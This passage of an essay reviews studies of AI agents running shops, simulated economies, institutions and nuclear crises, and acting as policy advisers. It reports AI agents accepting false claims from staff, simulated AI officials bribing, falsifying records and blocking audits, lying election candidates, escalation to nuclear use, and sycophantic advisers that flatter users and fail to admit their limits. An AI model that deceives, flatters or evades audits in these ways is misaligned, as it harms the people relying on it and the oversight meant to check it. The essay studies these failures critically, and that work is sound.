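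Staff could still manipulate the improved version. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them it was illegal. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the new manager. Claudius accepted this, then confused the name with the job and announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. When the experiment moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists soon had the agent under their influence too, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). These people were mostly joking, and a construction firm bidding for an Albanian motorway contract would have far more reason to try.

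In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It chooses the products and prices, while human employees greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It has also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

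Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June there were AI-run cafés as well as shops. Andon Labs runs them partly to find out what goes wrong, so opening more of them is not evidence that they are profitable. Agents do better in a simulated version of the vending business, where customers don't make unusual requests, such as for onion contracts. Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a simulated year.

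### Why long tasks are hard for agents

Several failures recur in these tests, although the researchers used different companies and mostly different models. Agents act on old information, as GPT-5.4 did. They analyse without acting, or cut back and wait when they should invest. They also trust people who are trying to exploit them. In another simulated start-up, Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, failing to recognise hostile clients caused 47% of bankruptcies. Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital.

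Memory is part of the problem, because a company produces far more text in 500 days than a model can take in at once. In the Princeton test, the software therefore clears the record of the agent's actions at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the agent's instructions and the notes it has written. CEO Arena uses a similar arrangement. In YC-Bench, how much a model used its notes was the best predictor of success.

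Running an organisation for longer is harder because small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of making a ruinous mistake in any week, independently of other weeks. Its chance of getting through *n* weeks without one is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If *q* is 1%, the agent has a 49% chance of getting through the 71 weeks of the Princeton simulation and a 12% chance of getting through a four-year term. To have a 90% chance over four years, it would have to make such a mistake less than once in about 2,000 weeks. Real mistakes are not independent, and most are not ruinous if someone notices them in time. An agent that checks its results and reverses bad decisions can therefore last much longer than one that makes as many mistakes but doesn't correct them.

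But shortening the task does not solve everything. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tried finished above its starting balance, perhaps partly because 50 days leaves little time to recover the cost of growth. The software around a model also affects its results. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse inside their developers' standard coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took fewer actions per simulated day. Some of what looks like a model's limit may come from this software, which engineers can improve quickly.

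These tests cover only some of the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra came first in CEO Arena, but that test included no Gemini 4 model, and its only Claude model was Sonnet 5, which is weaker than Fable 5. Fable 5 took the Princeton test but has not competed with Astra in either test. The finance-chief results date from March 2026, so the 16% survival rate probably understates what the newest models could do, though nobody can tell by how much until someone repeats the test.

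### What a government has that a company lacks

All these companies measure success only in money, but a government has no equivalent single measure. To score the minister in the hospital example, a simulation's designers would first have to choose how much money a minute in an ambulance is worth, and the public elects politicians largely to make choices of that kind.

A single measure also rewards behaviour that would be disastrous in government. Opus 4.8 and Sol both finished in the top three with no customers left, and Sol had none by day 420. This made some sense because the simulation ended on day 500 and counted only cash. A government could similarly show a healthy balance on election day if it stopped repairing bridges in its last year. The fixed rules in the Princeton test did well by advertising to only one of 26 customer groups. A company may do that, but a government also has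 to serve people who cost more than they pay in tax, including those who voted against it.

The simulated companies also leave out most of the bargaining that takes up a leader's day. In the Princeton simulation, large clients do negotiate, but by formula. A client has a highest price *C* that she would accept, and opens with an offer of *fC*, where *f* is a fraction. Each later offer closes part of the remaining gap:

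offer on turn *r* = *C* − *γʳ*(*C* − *fC*),

with *γ* between 0 and 1. If *C* is $100, *f* is 0.6 and *γ* is 0.5, the client offers $60, then $80, then $90. The agent needs only to be patient without waiting so long that the client stops replying. A legislator with a hospital in her district may have no price at all, or may want something unrelated, such as a railway station. She may also prefer the bill to fail because its failure would embarrass the government.

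An agent running a company in these simulations can lose customers to competitors, and bankruptcy ends a run, but no board, party or electorate can remove the agent for being unpopular. A human leader may drop a sound policy because she would lose office before it showed results, or keep a bad one because her supporters like it. These simulations don't test how an agent would handle that pressure. Researchers would need a simulation in which other players can vote against it.

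## How do AI agents govern simulated economies and states?

Other researchers have built simulations that include taxpayers, voters or hostile neighbours, which the simulated companies described above lack. Most of these simulations follow a similar design. Language models play the inhabitants, such as a teacher deciding how many hours to work, or the institutions, such as a central bank. One or more agents set policy. An ordinary program or another language model works out the consequences, such as how much tax each person owes, and reports them to the agents, which respond. A scoring rule then turns the outcome into a number.

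In game theory, a Stackelberg game is one in which a leader commits to a policy first and everyone else then does what suits them best. The leader's best policy is the one that scores highest after people have adjusted to it. For example, a 90% tax raises a lot of money if people keep working as before, but much less if they cut their hours.

### Setting taxes for 100 workers

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, tested tax policy in this way. They simulated 100 workers, giving each a short biography and a skill level drawn from American income data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. Workers choose their hours and earn their skill level multiplied by those hours. A planner agent sets the marginal tax rate, the tax on the next dollar earned, for each income bracket. The program shares all the revenue equally among the workers. Llama-3.1-8B,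 a small model from Meta, played both the planner and the workers.

The planner faces a trade-off between equality and output. It can tax high earners more and so give poor workers a larger payment, but skilled people may then work less, which leaves less to share. Its score is

welfare = Σ *uᵢ* / *zᵢ*,

where *zᵢ* is a worker's earnings before tax and *uᵢ* is her utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. Dividing by earnings gives someone on $20,000 five times the weight of someone on $100,000.

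A planner could raise this score by making everyone poorer. For example, if utility rose with the square root of income, halving everyone's income would cut each person's utility by 29% but double each person's weight, so the score would rise by 41%. Earnings before tax stayed stable in the runs that Karten and colleagues describe, so their planner does not seem to have done this.

They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

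marginal rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*).

Here *G* is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above a given income, *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises, and *e* measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. With *G* = 0.2, *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.25, the best rate is about 62%. Doubling *e* to 0.5 lowers the best rate to about 44%.

With seven brackets, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than actual American taxes, while a schedule meant to approximate the Saez optimum scored 114% higher. The Saez schedule also scored higher in a simpler version with three brackets. Overall, the planner scored between 10% and 35% lower than the Saez schedules. These results contradict the claim in Karten and colleagues' abstract that the planner improves on Saez. The researchers calculated the Saez schedules by adjusting the planner's own solution, so a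 better schedule may exist that neither method found.

The gain over American taxes is less impressive than it sounds, because Congress didn't design them to maximize this score, and real taxes pay for roads and an army, whereas the simulation returns all revenue as cash. The planner also had about 47 tax years of trial and error (6,000 steps, at 128 steps per tax year) to reach 90% of the best known score, while a finance minister gets four or five budgets before an election. When the tax year lasted only eight steps, workers had too little time to adjust, and the planner reached 62%.

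Karten and colleagues built on the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. The AI Economist also had a planner that learned to set taxes while simulated workers learned to respond, but the planner and workers were neural networks trained by trial and error, without language. With language models, researchers can read the reasons an agent gives for a tax, though those reasons may not have produced its choice.

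### A city and a town

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 15 years in a city of up to 1,000 households, with firms making 44 kinds of goods, a central bank and a government. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made most of the decisions. The government agent had instructions to improve the standard of living. Each month it received figures for output, unemployment and inequality, and could change taxes, invest, borrow, or adjust a basic income paid to every citizen.

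The central bank had much less freedom. It followed the Taylor rule, a standard formula that raises interest rates when inflation or output is too high, and each time moved the rate only a fifth of the way towards the formula's result. If the rate was 2% and the formula gave 6%, the bank set 2.8%. Its record is therefore more evidence about the formula than about a language model's judgement.

Feng and colleagues print one of the government agent's decisions in full. Food production had collapsed and unemployment was 33%. The government had 879 units of money in its account, no savings, and about 105,000 from the latest taxes. The agent called this balance "suitable for moderate investments" and ordered an investment of 500,000. In the same decision, it raised the basic income and cut taxes on households and firms. It could have borrowed but did not request a loan.

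That is a single decision by a weak model, and a newer model might well notice that the sums don't add up. But Feng and colleagues never scored the government's decisions. They tested whether the economy reproduced well-known patterns, such as inflation tending to be higher when unemployment is low, which can happen under a good government or a bad one.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. The model had no government, and the researchers made the policy changes themselves. When they raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level. Wages rose by 3%, which could easily be chance, and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of their menu items.

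Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 97% of the money. The researchers estimate that the agents spent 3–4% of the grant, compared with 20–50% for human households. Studies of people often cover several months, so the simulation's shorter period may explain part of the gap.

The difference would mislead any government that tested a stimulus in this town. If people spend a share *m* of extra income, and each purchase becomes someone else's income, a grant of 100 rupees produces total extra spending of

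100(*m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …) = 100*m* / (1 − *m*).

That is about 4 rupees with *m* = 0.04, and about 54 with *m* = 0.35, which is in the middle of the human range. An AI finance minister trained in Lakeside would conclude that cash grants do almost nothing in a recession.

### Corruption under three constitutions

A government also needs officials who follow the rules. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament under three invented constitutions. The one labelled "communist" has 21 institutions under a powerful central executive. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a planning commission. The "federal" one has 28, with a president, Congress, independent agencies and courts. The labels describe these simulations, not real countries.

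Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and looked for bribery, falsified records, blocked audits and similar abuses. A run counted as a governance failure if the model found even one sufficiently serious case with enough confidence. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 8 to 12 runs in each cell.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
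| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average failure rates vary more between the six models (43% to 100%) than between constitutions (68% to 89%). Vedanta and Kumaraguru nevertheless conclude that the constitution matters more than the model, except for models that fail nearly every time. Their conclusion fits the results for Claude and GPT-5 mini, whose combined failure rate ranges from 20% under the socialist rules to 78% under the federal ones.

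The paper's explanation is that shared power and oversight restrain corruption. But Claude failed twice as often under the federal constitution, which has the most oversight (auditors, two legislative chambers and a supreme court), as under central planning. The paper also suggests that very capable models can overwhelm the rules, but the models that always failed are much smaller than Claude.

The absolute rates are probably less reliable than the differences. The study covers 28,112 segments, or roughly 150 per run. If the judge wrongly flagged one segment in 200, more than half of honest runs of that length would count as failures. When people checked 200 segments, they disagreed with 18% of the judge's flags. One of the judge's model examples of corruption is "Black market fuel syndicates bribe lower-level transport officers and divert shipments", which an honest official might write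 when reporting a crime.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru also say that light safeguards, such as a charter forbidding bribes and collusion, help in some settings, but they report that they have not run the comparisons that would test the charter. The study is still a useful warning for Albania. Edi Rama's point that software has no cousins addresses nepotism, but an AI agent can still falsify a record or block an audit.

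### Elections among agents

In some simulations, agents can vote a leader out. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that share a resource, like fish in a lake. The stock doubles on average between harvests, up to a limit of 100 units. From a full stock, eight agents can safely take 6.25 units each, because the remaining 50 should grow back to 100. Each agent gains by taking more, but if they all do, the stock collapses.

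In each of up to six rounds, four candidates proposed a policy and the other agents voted. The candidates' instructions gave them different characters, from altruists to competitors who wanted to outdo everyone else. The winner saw the true harvest figures and reported on them to the group. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long.

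Elections mainly protected the groups from bad leaders. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with elected leaders had an average total harvest of 179, compared with 118 for groups without a leader. The average was 221 under a permanent leader who cared about the group and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. Appointing a permanent leader would therefore work better than elections if a good leader could be reliably identified, but governments rarely have that knowledge. The comparison with leaderless groups is also somewhat unfair, because most of the groups with elections contained altruists who took less for themselves whether or not they won.

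The benefit almost disappeared when Faulkner and colleagues allowed the agents to lie and chose mostly selfish candidates. GPT-4o groups then averaged 122, hardly better than the 118 for deceptive groups with no leader. One candidate was public-spirited, but the voters had to work out which one from what the candidates said.

Karten and colleagues also added elections to their tax simulation. In a group of three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. In the group of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's taxes. Neither study tests whether an agent would abandon a sound policy to stay in office, because candidates had little to lose if they were defeated.

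### Nuclear crises

Leaders in a crisis have to judge an opponent who may be lying. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several models, now old, tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games.

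On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a side 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
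| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game to the other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games against the other models. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and wrongly treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was played both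 with and without a deadline.

The game may have encouraged escalation. The rules always produced a winner, so a compromise that left both countries safe earned no special credit. The random accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The simulated leaders also had no voters or advisers to answer to, whereas Eisenhower made his officials argue in front of him before he decided. A model may also take more risks in an obvious game than it would with real missiles.

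No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether human leaders would have been more restrained under the same rules. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did include people, and Payne reports that it found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This finding makes it less likely that the rules of Payne's game alone explain his results. But neither study tests how models would behave as advisers to a human leader.

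### Do simulated citizens behave like people?

Most of these results depend on language models standing in for people. In the tax simulation, the same model plays the planner and the workers. The planner may predict the workers well because both were trained on the same text, an advantage it would not have with human taxpayers.

Simulated citizens may also agree more than people do. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, all the voters ran on the same model and had the same neutral personality, and competitive candidates often received no votes. Faulkner and colleagues also cite research showing that language models represent some groups of voters poorly and miss much of what influences individuals.

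Adding more citizens does not solve this. Suppose the errors in any two simulated citizens' answers have a correlation of ρ because they share a model. For estimating an average, *N* of them are then worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent people. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred citizens are worth about five, and a million are still worth about five. A government that tested a hospital closure on a million simulated patients could be very precise about the wrong answer.

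A simulation can also look realistic because textbook economics is already in the model's training data or its instructions. Feng and colleagues count it as a success that their simulated households followed Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer. But the households' instructions were to allocate "a lower percentage to food" if their income increased, so the pattern mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

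Training a model on economics texts does not guarantee that it will behave realistically. The models in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town had probably been trained on a great deal of writing about how demand affects wages and prices, yet the business owners hardly changed them. The design may partly explain this, because the menus started with fixed prices and owners had to choose to change them. Regmi and colleagues suggest testing whether reminding owners that they can raise wages would change the result. If it did, a policy's outcome in the simulation would depend partly on how the researchers worded the instructions.

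The choice of model matters too. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same, median wealth fell by 23% and every other outcome they compared also changed. Short simulations can also mislead. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was .96, which suggested almost no economic mobility. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to .75.

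Researchers can check for some of these problems by repeating a policy test with several models, wordings and time spans. If the same tax performs best every time, the result is less likely to depend on one set-up, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Comparing a model's forecasts with the effects of real legislation is a harder test, because the forecasts must match the behaviour of real people rather than language models.

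## How good is AI policy advice, and do leaders decide better with it?

An AI adviser doesn't have to win votes or manage staff, so the advisory role is less demanding than the executive role. Researchers can also test advice fairly directly by comparing it with later events or experts' recommendations. But good advice improves a decision only if the leader can tell when to follow it.

### Predicting who gains and who loses

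*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with the recorded effects of real policies. It covers 1,233 laws, regulations and other official measures on AI, and human annotators coded 679 cases from cited evidence. A model receives a summary of a measure, sometimes with a dated list of earlier events, but nothing that reveals what happened next. It then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 groups it will affect, and whether each affected group will gain or lose.

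A model's training data may include reports of how a past policy turned out. To avoid this, Le and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, and tested it on measures from 2024 onwards. This makes the test fairer, but the main scores are for a model that is now very old.

Designers of policy simulations often give each interest group its own agent, hoping this will capture the group's position better. Le and colleagues tested this by giving the same evidence to a single model that handled all the groups together and to separate agents that each represented one group.

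| Method | Which groups the policy affects | Whether they gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model considers all groups together | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Separate agents, no contact | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Separate agents, one revision after seeing the others' positions | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, three rounds of messages | – | 0.70 |

These are F1 scores, calculated as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

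where *P* is the share of the model's positive answers that are right and *R* is the share of real cases that it finds. The last column averages the scores for gains and losses. A typical measure affects about five of the 34 groups, so a program that always answered "affected" would have *P* = 5/34, *R* = 1 and a score of about 0.26. The separate agents did hardly better than that.

Splitting the reasoning among agents therefore made the predictions worse, and three rounds of messages recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in predicting gains and losses. An agent speaking for one group tended to assume that the policy concerned that group. It also missed comparisons between groups, which matter because a rule that restrains online platforms may help consumers and regulators. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, ten agents sent 270 messages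 meant to persuade one another, and none changed its position.

The messages may still suggest who would lobby whom, which a single forecast leaves out. But on this evidence, a minister who wants to know whom a bill will hurt would do better to ask one model about everyone at once. Training on past cases also raised a small model's score for gains and losses from 0.60 to 0.72, though on a different set of cases, so those figures aren't comparable with the table.

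Models look better at predicting whether a measure will pass, but much of this ability is superficial. Le and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on adopted and failed measures, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.80 from the summary alone and 0.89 with the list of earlier events. Predictions based only on the measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86. Only 14 of the 558 AI bills the researchers found in recent Congresses had become law, so predicting that a bill there will fail is usually correct.

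They have also recorded predictions for 68 undecided measures and plan to score them after Congress adjourns in January 2027. Such predictions can test the newest models fairly because no training text contains the answers.

### Forecasting events

A government also needs forecasts of things it doesn't control, such as whether a neighbouring government will fall. Researchers usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

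*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when given the crowd's forecasts.

Models have improved since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 projection by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They got this date by extending past progress in a straight line. It is unclear whether models have reached that level.

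*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested AI forecasts of football matches that had not yet been played, so the models could not have seen the results. Before each of the 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok each searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and placed an imaginary $100 bet. None forecast more accurately than the betting market, as measured by Brier score. Their returns ranged from −18% to +10%, and none made a profit by betting against the market.

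Betting odds are a demanding standard because people with money at stake set them. Where a good market exists, a government can use the odds. Most policy questions have no such market, so even a model that forecasts about as well as an informed member of the public could be useful.

A larger gap between these tests and policy advice is that advice requires a forecast for each option. A minister deciding whether to close a hospital needs one forecast for closing it and another for keeping it open. She will see only one outcome, so nobody can fully score the advice. A model with an excellent record of forecasting elections and football may still be poor at estimating what difference a decision would make.

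### Choosing between policies

Choosing the best policy takes more than forecasts. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices of homelessness policy with those of local experts. Each scenario described a dilemma facing a non-profit organisation and four possible policies. Two experts from each of three cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana) ranked the options in ten scenarios about their own city.

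GPT-4.1's first choice matched the experts' first choices 50% of the time in Barcelona, 55% in Johannesburg and 50% in South Bend, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The two experts in each city agreed with each other 50%, 50% and 20% of the time, so the model agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. Each city had only ten scenarios, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Matching an expert is also weak evidence of good advice when the experts agree this little.

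GPT-4.1 favoured policies that protected people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose policies that gave people skills or reconnected them with a community. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, for example, the model chose a monitored car park, and the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that the model's preference may arise because its training text comes mostly from certain parts of the world, but they did not test this.

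They also simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed, and the model's policies met homeless people's needs slightly better. But the simulation covered only two months, which is too short for job training or community ties to show much benefit. Another language model translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, and GPT-4.1 itself had written nearly all the scenarios and options. The result is too weak to show that the experts were wrong.

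### Reading the rules and admitting ignorance

Much of an adviser's work is more routine. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides this work into collecting, interpreting and synthesising material, and drafting, and describes drafting as perhaps the task language models currently do best. But fluent drafts can hide mistakes about the rules.

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on Chinese and English policy documents. The models had to find and explain a clause, propose a solution that fitted the policy, or judge whether something complied with it. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 77% of answers correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 71%. Judging compliance was the hardest task, with average scores of 56% in Chinese and 60% in English. In one case, two small models cited a requirement for "data privacy compliance" that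 was not in the policy.

The researchers also measured how closely the wording of each answer resembled a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were the closest in wording but the least accurate, at 40%. A minister skimming its advice would recognise the official language and could easily miss an error.

These scores are out of date, and they depend on language models, which wrote the questions and marked the answers. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on similar questions, raising its accuracy from about 53% to 96%. That is impressive for an inexpensive system, but the same process produced the training and test questions, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that process.

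An adviser should also notice when a question has no good answer. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for Dutch government use in *From Values to Benchmarks*. City of Amsterdam staff told them it was acceptable for a model not to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. The researchers therefore wrote 530 Dutch prompts with problems such as a false premise, missing information or a need for recent news, and counted how often each model pointed out the problem.

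GPT-5 scored highest on factual knowledge, at 0.76, but admitted its limits in only 14% of cases, the lowest share of any model tested. The older GPT-4o did so in 43%. A government that chose among these models by factual score alone would have picked the one least likely to tell a minister that her question made no sense. Samson and colleagues think developers may have trained recent models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. GPT-5 might do better in normal use, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

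### What a leader gains from advice

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether ministers, or the officials who brief them, make better policy decisions with a language model. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, but this figure does not measure the quality of their decisions.

Experiments in other fields give mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 of them in 2024 and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is mostly what ministers use advice for.

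Suppose a minister is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and her AI adviser on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 45% of questions, and the adviser will be right in two-thirds of those cases. If she always follows its advice, she will be right 75% of the time. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 67.5% of the time. To beat the adviser, she has to pick the right side in more than two-thirds of their disagreements, so she needs some ability to spot its mistakes.

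If she accepts advice only when it agrees with her, it never changes her decisions, so she stays at 60% and only becomes more confident.

### Following advice too readily, or only when it is welcome

People show automation bias when they follow a machine without checking it enough. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Selective adherence is the opposite failure, in which people give more weight to advice that fits what they already believe.

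In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow advice more often when it matches stereotypes. Participants made a personnel decision about teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and also saw information that cast doubt on the prediction. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, repeated this result and found that people followed the advice more often when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

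The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more careful. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the public.

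These results are only partly reassuring, because people who trusted the algorithm no more than an expert may still not have checked the advice of either one well. The algorithm also gave only a prediction, while a language model can offer arguments and respond to objections.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), a small study, experts sorted documents on Indian AI policy by topic. With a language model's suggestions they worked much faster but tended to keep its broad, generic topics, while experts without suggestions devised topics tailored to the documents. Officials who start from a model's list of options for a hospital could similarly overlook a local option missing from the list.

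*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a paper on Romanian legislation, describes the politician as a principal who delegates work to an agent that may know more than she does and may not share her aims. It uses the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way the limits of the politician, the model and whoever evaluates the model can add to one another. In the hospital example, the model might overlook the mountain road, the official might check only for errors in the text, and the minister might assume that the official had checked everything.

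### Advisers that agree with the leader

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Feedback training can produce it even if raters prefer agreement only very slightly. The model that predicts their ratings usually puts the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score it gives each answer. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. Agreement is then worth ln(.55/.45), or about 0.20 points.

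In the standard theory, training the language model on these scores multiplies the odds of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training never fully reaches this result and rewards many other things, but it can turn a preference that raters barely notice into a strong tendency in the model.

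In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better. The experiments did not test policy decisions, but if people prefer an adviser that misleads them, asking ministers how satisfied they are will not reveal the problem. The Amsterdam results from 2026 also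 point to sycophancy, since one of the weaknesses measured was failing to correct a user's false premise.

Flattery makes an adviser less useful to a leader. Suppose half of her plans are good, and an honest adviser endorses 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. Its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 73%. If an adviser instead endorses plans regardless of merit half the time and is honest otherwise, its endorsement raises the chance to only 58%, and it objects to 35% of bad plans instead of 70%. Its objections are as informative as an honest adviser's, because it objects only when it is being honest, but the leader hears half as many.

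This loss matters less when a leader's staff speak freely, because someone else will probably object. It is more serious for a leader like Lyndon Johnson, whose staff agreed with him out of fear. An AI system has no career to protect, so it could in principle tell him what Chester Cooper did not dare to. A sycophantic system would also agree with him, and he might take its agreement more seriously than his staff's because he assumed that software had no reason to please him.

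### Why persuasive advice need not be good advice

An AI adviser can also mislead a leader by arguing well for a bad policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for a median of 14 minutes.

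The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies, the AI still had a 4.1-point advantage.

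The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at changing what people did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much they say. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only .05 with their sense that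 it had lied or made things up.

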